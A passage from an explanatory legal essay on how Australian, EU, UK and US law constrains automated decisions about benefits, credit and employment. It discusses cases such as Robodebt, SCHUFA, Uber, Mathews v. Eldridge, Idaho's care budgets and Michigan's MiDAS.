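The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the department had not met the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had denied this in an email, using nearly the same words. The email was about whether experts could examine the algorithm if someone gave it to them, while the Ombudsman was concerned with what the public could see. On 6 October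 the department had published information about the funding algorithm, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or measure how often they were wrong. The report recommended changing the law so that assessment delegates could replace a decision that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The change would cover the woman whose answers were all accurate. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

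In an interim report in November, a Senate committee went further and called for immediate legislation to restore the override. It blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The tool is unlikely to be the only cause. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits for assessments and services, the structure of co-payments, higher prices and too much reliance on hardship applications. Restoring the override would leave most of those problems in place.

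The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of that year. Because the Act leaves the criteria and methods to the rules, the government could probably create at least part of the new route by changing the rules. How much the route helps will depend on who can use it and whether the reviewer may change the level the algorithm set even when every answer in the questionnaire was accurate.

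### The government's reasons for a fixed result

The department wants people with similar needs to receive similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious aim because human decision-makers can differ widely, as the US asylum figures showed. After two hours with a frightened woman and her exhausted daughter, one assessor may find it hard to recommend less than the family hoped for, while another may be stricter.

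Funds are also limited. Under section 91 of the Act, the number of available places can depend on how much of the year's budget remains. If assessors raised many people's levels, the same budget would pay for fewer places, which would disadvantage people still waiting, whom the assessors never meet. The government released 83,000 additional home-support places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 the following year. Even so, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

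This is a better argument for controlling overrides than for banning them. The department could require a second opinion, limit the number of increases or publish each assessor's override rate. Any of these would restrain generous assessors while still leaving a way to help someone whose situation the questionnaire does not capture. Treating equal answers equally is also fair only if the answers are accurate. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that errors can compound. A wrong answer about the woman's memory might lower both her funding level and her priority, so she would wait longer and receive less help.

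The department also insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence but a process that follows written rules, and the audit office calls it a "rules-based algorithm". This is partly right, since the tool does not learn from each new case and the same answers always produce the same level. But its third layer came from fitting equations to data, so nobody could work out the woman's level from the published rules alone. Her legal position would be the same if the department replaced the equations with a neural network or a table on paper, because the wording of the rules is what prevents the assessor from changing the level.

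### Legal authority as a safeguard

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* treats the two programmes as part of a series of attempts to hand decisions to computers. They would look very different in court. Robodebt's software applied a test that the statute did not contain, so a judge could compare that test with the statute and find the debt invalid. The law was a safeguard in that sense, and it eventually forced the government to return the money, but it was slow. More than four years passed between the start of the scheme and the *Amato* orders, and in that time the government could ignore an unpublished ruling, leave adverse advice in draft and cancel the debt of someone who sued.

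The woman at level 3 would have a much harder case. The Act allows a program to decide, the rules prescribe the method, and the program followed it. She could argue that the rules go beyond what the Act permits or are irrational, as the four mothers argued about universal credit in the UK. She could also question whether the equations come from the kind of scientific study that section 81 requires. Both arguments would need expert evidence, and success might lead only to a better-drafted rule.

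Legal authority brought some openness that Robodebt lacked. The department had to publish which decisions it had automated, and must report each year how many of them it replaced and what kinds of mistake it found. The Act lets the woman seek reconsideration and identifies the official who must answer for the result. Because the rules are public, senators could see what they wanted to change. But these duties do not require anyone to check whether level 3 meets her needs. Parliament approved the use of a program in general terms, and assessors learned from a manual, published the day before it took effect, that they could not change the program's result.

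Robodebt's designers had considered asking parliament to change the law. If parliament had agreed, the man who lost his job halfway through the year might still have received a demand for 5,200 dollars, and Deanna Amato would probably have lost her case.

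## Article 22 of the GDPR

If the woman at level 3 lived in the European Union, she could also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data there since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", with three exceptions. It covers banks and employers as well as government departments. Its protection depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision, regardless of who had the legal power to make it.

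### Origins in France and the 1995 Directive

The rule is much older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred public bodies and companies from judging people's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state, covering significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work, for example. The European Commission worried in its 1992 explanation of the draft directive that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility.

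Article 22 covers any automated processing, "including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or economic situation. The GDPR's preamble, however, describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. A department could therefore argue that the article doesn't cover a program that only checks whether a claimant is over 67, although the article's own wording suggests that it does.

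### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU explained these three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. Under that test Article 22 would have nothing to regulate, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

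The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it would let an organisation avoid the article by having an officer click "confirm". European data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. A refusal that software sends before anyone opens the file is clearly based solely on automated processing. So is a refusal that software fills in and an officer accepts without reading the evidence, though that is harder to prove.

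The last condition excludes trivial matters. Refusing someone a benefit that the law provides has a legal effect. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Choosing which shoe advertisement to show someone would not normally qualify.

### An authorising law with conditions

An organisation may still leave a significant decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

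A welfare department can rarely rely on the exceptions for contract and consent. Benefits are not paid under a contract, and a claimant who must accept automation or go without money has not consented freely. The department therefore needs a law authorising the automated decision, and Article 22 requires that law to lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. German and French rules on automated official decisions must meet this requirement.

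The exception grants authority subject to conditions. Section 6A of Australia's social security law would not meet them, because it contains a power and a deeming clause but no safeguards. The Australian law on SMS sender IDs would come closer, because it requires notice that a program made the decision and provides for review.

Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for automated decisions based on a contract or consent, but does not specify them for decisions authorised by law. The Court of Justice of the EU used the GDPR's preamble to specify much of what an authorising law must contain. A national law must require appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, data security and protection against discrimination. It must also give people at least the same rights as they have under a contract or consent to obtain human intervention, to be heard and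 to challenge the decision. The GDPR's general principles, including accuracy, also apply, so a parliament cannot authorise profiling that disregards them.

The woman at level 3 could insist that a person review her case, and the reviewer could correct a false answer about who washes her. But if the rules prescribe level 3 for her true answers, the reviewer may have no power to award level 5. She could argue that a reviewer who cannot change the result provides only token intervention. The government could reply that Article 22 guarantees her a human reviewer but does not give that reviewer discretion that national law withholds. The text of Article 22 does not settle which of them is right.

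Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, including health data. A solely automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case only with suitable safeguards. The man's hospital bill probably counts as health data, so a program would need this stronger legal basis to take it into account, even though he would be treated badly if the program ignored it.

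### The SCHUFA score

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the past behavior of others in the group to calculate a score for how likely the person is to, for example, repay a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

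OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023, the Court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The term "decision" was broad enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. A score that played such a "determining role" significantly affected the applicant, even though the bank sent the refusal.

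The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have asked both companies and learned very little.

The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. SCHUFA therefore had to fit within an exception even if no applicant objected. A German statute on credit scoring was the obvious candidate, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the statute qualified.

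### A legal test based on practical control

Only the bank had the legal authority to grant or refuse the loan. The Court nevertheless held that SCHUFA had the duties of a decision-maker, because the score it calculated determined the result in nearly every case. In the terms used for public officials, practical control had moved to SCHUFA.

Under *Bond*, an Australian court would probably treat the same score as a preliminary step, although the concern in *Bond* about delaying inquiries hardly applies when a company calculates scores in bulk.

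The European approach is awkward because whether a score counts as an automated decision can depend on how the recipient uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below 50, while the second has a loan officer examine each applicant's income and savings. The score is an automated decision when the first bank receives it but may not be when the second does. SCHUFA could ask its customers to promise in their contracts not to rely too heavily on scores, but it would still know little about what their loan officers actually do.

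It is unclear how strongly a bank must draw on the score for Article 22 to apply, because the Court used "almost all cases" to describe the facts before it, not to set a threshold. A bank that refuses 70 percent of low-scoring applicants may or may not draw strongly on the score. Even a refusal rate of 97 percent might not show that it does, because people with low scores may also have low incomes, which the bank checks separately.

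Comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold would provide better evidence. If a bank refuses 95 percent of applicants who score 49 and 30 percent of those who score 50, the score probably explains most of the difference, because the two groups are otherwise likely to be very similar. Applicants can't make this comparison themselves because the bank holds the data. The GDPR helps them by requiring the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) to be able to demonstrate that it complies, but SCHUFA may not have the bank's data either.

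It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within one organisation. The Court was concerned about three separate parties, one of which could not explain another's score. A welfare department has all the information if its own program scores claimants and its own officers decide the claims. It could argue that no gap exists and that the only issue is whether its officers were meaningfully involved.

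Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a similar arrangement on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. The public employment service had planned to use an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, with its own advisers making the final decision about support. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate would determine the advisers' decisions. It evidently did not think the service could avoid Article 22 just because the algorithm and the advisers belonged to the same organisation.

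### Explaining the result

The preamble to the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but Article 22 itself does not. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice found a basis for it in another GDPR provision, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

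A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer won a ruling that the agency had to explain the assessment, but could not get the authorities in Vienna to enforce it.

The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that an agency might show how far different data would have changed the result. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's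 interest against the customer's.

Such an explanation could be very useful to the man refused a benefit. If the department tells him that he would have qualified with 4,900 dollars in the bank, and that his hospital debt made no difference, he knows exactly what to contest. A fluent letter written by a language model might not meet the standard, since the model's stated reasons may differ from the principles the system actually applied. The right lets him understand and challenge the rule about savings, but it does not entitle him to a better rule.

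### Token review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review closely in three judgments of 4 April 2023 on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One judgment concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialists in its risk team then investigated and had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

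The appeal court concluded that Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts were solely automated because the human contribution was little more than "purely symbolic". Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side before closing the accounts. In the case against Ola, the court ordered the company to explain automated systems that included a fraud probability score for drivers.

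The burden of proof made a great difference because it fell on Uber, which had to prove that its reviewers had made a real contribution. A general description of its procedure was not enough. In Australia and the United States, claimants usually have to prove that an officer gave their case no thought. A department in Uber's position might have to produce training records, time logs and examples of reviewers disagreeing with the software. A low override rate would not decide the matter by itself.

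The judgments did not get the drivers all the information they wanted. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for not giving two of them enough information. The financial risk has since become much greater. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links decisions covered by Article 22 to an 825-million-euro fine on Uber.

### The Digital Omnibus

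On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included two changes to Article 22. The first would have replaced the words "right not to be subject" with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of Article 22's three existing exceptions applied. The second would have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

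The first change would have altered less than it seems, because the new wording still allowed automation only within the three exceptions. But a court may interpret exceptions more generously when the main rule is worded as a permission. The second change was more substantial. Suppose an online lender could have an employee assess each application in two days. On a strict reading of the existing text, automating the decision is not necessary for the loan contract, because the employee could make it. Under the Commission's wording, the employee's availability would not matter.

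The Commission justified its proposal on grounds of legal certainty. Under a strict reading, the contract exception would rarely apply, because a person could make almost any decision given enough time. Business groups also wanted simpler rules. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv described the later retreat from GDPR simplification as a step in entirely the wrong direction.

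Liberties, a European civil liberties group, argued that the changes could lead to more automation and weaken people's right to object to automated decisions, citing the Dutch welfare scandal. That example does not fit the proposal well, because welfare decisions normally depend on an authorising law, and the Commission did not propose changing that exception. The objection is stronger for loans and insurance, where companies can rely on a contract.

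The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. A first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), followed on 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

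Amendments to Article 22 returned in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise of 21 May. The text kept the traditional "right not to be subject" and the safeguards, but its preamble appears to have retained the Commission's main point about contracts, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The governments thus rejected the new framing but apparently accepted much of its practical effect for lenders and insurers. The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 22 June, had much the same wording on Article 22.

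Member states' ambassadors were due to approve that draft in June, but it lacked support and came off their agenda (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The main disputes were over other subjects, including cookies and trade secrets. Another attempt to agree failed on 7 October, but an agreement followed on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the agreed position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22.

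None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider, and Rudl expects it to settle its position in February 2027. It must do so before it can begin negotiating with the Council. The original Article 22 and the Court's strict reading of it continue to apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through product design. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

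High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 of the Act could therefore matter to a department whose officers review an AI system's recommendations, even where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. But the Act covers only AI and generally excludes software that just carries out rules written by people, so a program that applies a points table could fall under Article 22 but not Article 14.

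These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new deadlines took effect in July 2026.

### The United Kingdom's permissive rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. These generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by software alone if they apply safeguards.

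| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Test for automation | "Based solely on automated processing" | "No meaningful human involvement" |
| Health and other sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
| Who can refine the test | Mainly courts and regulators | Courts, regulators and ministers, by regulation |

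The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For an online lender, this differs little from the EU's contract exception, which carries similar rights. The change matters more to an organisation that has no contract with the person, no authorising law and no consent. For example, a letting agent that automatically rejects prospective tenants no longer has to argue that automation is necessary.

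The new articles lift a restriction in data protection law, but they do not give public bodies the power to make decisions. A British welfare department still needs a provision such as section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 before a computer can decide a claim. If the claim involves a hospital bill, the department must also satisfy the stricter rules on health data.

Parliament included meaningful involvement in the statute but did not fully define it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This gives a claimant some support for an argument like the one in SCHUFA, since an officer who relies almost entirely on a risk score contributes little judgment of her own. Ministers can also make regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve them, specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Such regulations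 could make the law clearer, or could declare a quick human approval sufficient.

The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020, gives a more practical test. The test is whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have real authority and competence to depart from the recommendation. An officer with six minutes, a daily target and no access to the hospital bill would struggle to meet that standard, even if her job description left her completely free to disagree.

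The ICO's test concerns work done before a decision, while the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions depend heavily on what the affected person does afterwards. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them ask for human intervention, the reviewers can correct at most 50 refusals unless they also check the other files for the same mistake, which the new articles do not expressly require.

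## Due process in the United States

The US Constitution can require the government to hear people before software decides against them, whereas the UK's safeguards mostly help people afterward. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal and state governments to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. When judges apply these amendments to an automated benefit cut, they ask whether the claimant had a protected interest in the money, and what notice and hearing the government owed the claimant. They seldom consider whether any law allowed software to make the cut.

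Some US statutes specify who must decide. Federal law requires states to use civil servants hired on merit as the "personnel" who certify households for food assistance. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out a possible loophole, since software is not staff and the word "personnel" may not cover it. The best-known challenges to automated decisions have relied instead on due process, or on the rules that agencies must follow when they make regulations.

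### Goldberg v. Kelly and Mathews v. Eldridge

The modern law begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare in New York City. A caseworker who thought someone no longer qualified would recommend ending their payments. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. Recipients could send that official a written statement, but they could not appear in person or question witnesses until after their payments had stopped. One recipient, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

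The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the payments, because a mistake could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and let recipients speak and question hostile witnesses. Recipients could bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. An impartial official had to decide the case, give reasons and identify the evidence for the decision. A dispute like DeJesus's depends largely on whom the official believes, which is hard to judge from written statements alone.

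The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976, limited how far that protection extends. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. Claimants in his position could answer the evidence in writing before the payments stopped, but a decision after a full hearing took more than a year. The Court ruled that the government did not have to hold that hearing first. It told judges to weigh three factors:

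- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so the Court thought that most recipients could wait longer than people on welfare. It also thought that doctors' written reports were good evidence, and that money spent on ineligible claimants might leave less for deserving ones. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had reportedly lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

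The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants who appealed after a failed reconsideration won 58.6 percent of the time. The reversal rate among all denials was 12.2 percent, or 3.3 percent excluding mistakes that the agency had corrected at reconsideration. All three figures can be accurate, because people with strong cases are more likely to keep appealing. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not controlling.

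### The balance for one automated cut

Suppose software cuts a disabled woman's care budget by $3,000 a year, and 10 percent of such cuts are wrong. Her expected loss from a mistake is $300. Suppose also that an official could check each cut before it takes effect, and that this would cost the state $100 a case and catch 60 percent of the mistakes. The check would prevent $180 of her expected loss, which is more than it would cost.

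Let *p* be the chance of a mistake, *v* the share of mistakes that the safeguard catches, *L* the loss from a mistake and *C* the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having when *p* × *v* × *L* is greater than *C*.

| Share of cuts that are wrong | Expected loss per person | Loss the check prevents | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 | $18 | $100 |
| 5% | $150 | $90 | $100 |
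| 10% | $300 | $180 | $100 |
| 15% | $450 | $270 | $100 |

The check becomes worthwhile once about 5.6 percent of the cuts are wrong. A state that has never measured its error rate cannot know whether it is that high. The Supreme Court did not reduce its test to a formula, and it said that financial cost alone does not settle the matter. The calculation also leaves out what the woman suffers if nobody comes to help her out of bed. But it shows that the answer depends heavily on the error rate, which agencies often do not have.

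The balance becomes harder to apply when one fault affects many people. Suppose the state sets 3,600 budgets, and a single wrong line of code leaves 360 people 3,000 dollars short each year, a total loss of 1.08 million dollars a year. An expert could find the fault for 20,000 dollars, or about 56 dollars for each person affected. Spending 20,000 dollars would be absurd in a single hearing where only 3,000 dollars is at stake, so a judge who considers only that case will tend to reject the one safeguard that would help everyone affected.

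Hearings alone do not solve the problem, because they correct budgets only for people who appeal and do not require anyone to fix the code. Human caseworkers also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, while a program repeats the same error in every case it affects. Under *Mathews*, courts also measure the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A program that is right 98 percent of the time does well on that test, even if the other 2 percent are all the people who need care at night.

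### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and software calculated a budget from the answers. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

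The participants sued in January 2012 after the state reduced their budgets. Officials refused to disclose the formula because it was a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants. The court ordered the state to restore the earlier budgets while the case continued, and later extended the order to everyone in the programme. The group valued the extended order at more than 16 million dollars in *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

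The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built the program. The state began with 3,512 participant records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. One record gave a participant a budget of 24 million dollars. The state's own staff estimated that between 10 and 15 percent of participants would get too little, though nobody had checked the actual number. Officials had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed on request, but the state had since abolished those reviews. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the program regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

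The appeals process could not make up for these faults. Two managers decided whether a participant needed more money for "health and safety", a phrase that no statute or regulation defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers had no power to raise a budget. They refused to let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, although a few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher held the copyright and feared that copying would reduce sales. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian to help them appeal.

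Judge Winmill weighed the publisher's interest against the risk of error and found that the ban on the booklet violated due process. He held that the program's unreliability also violated due process, because it took people's benefits arbitrarily. Idaho could still set budgets by software, but he gave the state 90 days to file four plans for letting participants use the booklet in appeals, finding each participant a competent helper, defining "health and safety", and improving the program and testing it regularly.

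Idaho was slow to introduce a new system after the plaintiffs won. The parties settled in 2016, and the state later considered an assessment tool whose publisher barred benefit recipients from seeing the manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled in 2023 that an unconditional ban "defies logic". Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) lists the options she left open, including limited disclosure, independent assessors who could use the manual to help with appeals, and a different tool. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the process. The ACLU of Idaho reported in November 2025 that the state still had not introduced a fair system.

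### Secret scores for teachers and defendants

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared pupils' test results with a statistical prediction. Teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. SAS kept the code secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' scores.

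In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge dismissed most of the teachers' claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that people with a protected interest in their jobs needed some way to find errors in the scores. In his view, SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently check, and paid $237,000 towards their legal costs.

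Eric Loomis had less success challenging his sentence in Wisconsin. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers entered into COMPAS, but its developer would not disclose how the program weighed them.

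In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a COMPAS risk score. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Under the ruling, judges may consider a risk score, but the score may not determine the sentence, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, for example that the method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly.

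The difference from Houston is easy to defend if the judge had enough other reasons, but that is hard to verify. A judge who has seen "high risk" may find the rest of the file more worrying and still sincerely believe that the score made no difference. The ruling therefore relies on the judge's account of their own reasoning. Cases about officials who approve a program's recommendations have the same weakness.

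### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's MiDAS system compared what unemployed people and their employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two conflicted. It could treat silence or certain answers as evidence of fraud. Gilman reports that, over about two years, it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement. It demanded repayment plus a 400 percent penalty, so someone accused of taking 1,000 dollars too much owed 5,000. More than a thousand of those accused went bankrupt.

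Most accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from the unemployment agency's own review of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, although Gilman attributes it to an audit. Applied to all 40,000 accusations, it would mean about 37,000 were false, but the error rate in the remaining cases may have been different. Ho and colleagues cite a separate criticism from 2016, when the state auditor found that the agency had not fully analysed and validated its data to help identify payments that needed further review.

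In *Cahoo v. SAS*, some of the accused sued agency staff and the contractors behind the system in federal court. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, let their due process claims proceed in 2019. The plaintiffs could not sue as a class because MiDAS had affected them in different ways, and only four remained. In 2023 the court held that the agency's supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The four had received notices and could have asked for a hearing before the state took any money. The court regarded MiDAS's finding of fraud as an internal step that deprived nobody of property, much as the High Court of Australia treated the finding about Alan Bond.

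*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was instead brought in state court under Michigan's constitution. The state had seized Grant Bauserman's tax refund after wrongly accusing him of fraud. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The decision only allowed the claim to proceed, although Ho and colleagues describe it as a finding that MiDAS was unconstitutional. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle for $20 million, seven years after the fully automated accusations had ended.

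Neither court had to decide how much testing a system like MiDAS needs before a state uses it to accuse anyone. Ho and colleagues complain that the federal case depended largely on the exact wording of notices. A state could respond by rewriting its notices and keeping the faulty program.

### When new software is a new rule

Another argument relies on the duty to publish proposed rules for comment, which Colorado's programmers had bypassed, rather than on the *Mathews* balance. If a program fixes what people receive and officials cannot depart from it, installing the program can amount to making a rule. The supervisor who approves the software may have no power to make a rule alone.

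In Arkansas, nurses used their own judgment for about 17 years to decide how many hours of help disabled people needed at home, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state introduced an algorithm that put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. The recipients who sued said it had cut their care by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage, a legal research service, lists consequences that included missed meals and hours in soiled clothing.

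The state had published a notice about renewing and combining its care programmes, but the claimants said it did not mention the new method. In *Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours because the state had probably not given proper notice. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen made a final decision on that point and banned the algorithm until the state had properly adopted a rule, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports.

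The state adopted an emergency rule the same week without the usual public notice. It argued that the ban had left it with no way to assess people. Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, replied that nurses could use their judgment again. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt, but in April 2019 the state's supreme court overturned the contempt order by five votes to two. It found that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's requirements. The two dissenting judges thought the department had gone around his order.

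Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018 because the state had held five public hearings and made a permanent rule. This made the algorithm lawful again, but the state replaced it with another assessment method in January 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that about 30 people had contacted De Liban's organisation after the new method ended their care.

The rulemaking argument has a large practical advantage over due process, because one successful case can stop a program for everybody. Claimants do not have to show that the program made a mistake in their own case, and the state has to explain its method in public. However, an agency can adopt the same formula again once it has followed the correct procedure. It can also argue that the software merely applies an existing rule or helps staff, and so may not need public comment. That argument would be weak if the program gives one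 person 20 hours and forbids the nurse to give 30, but stronger if it only suggests 20.

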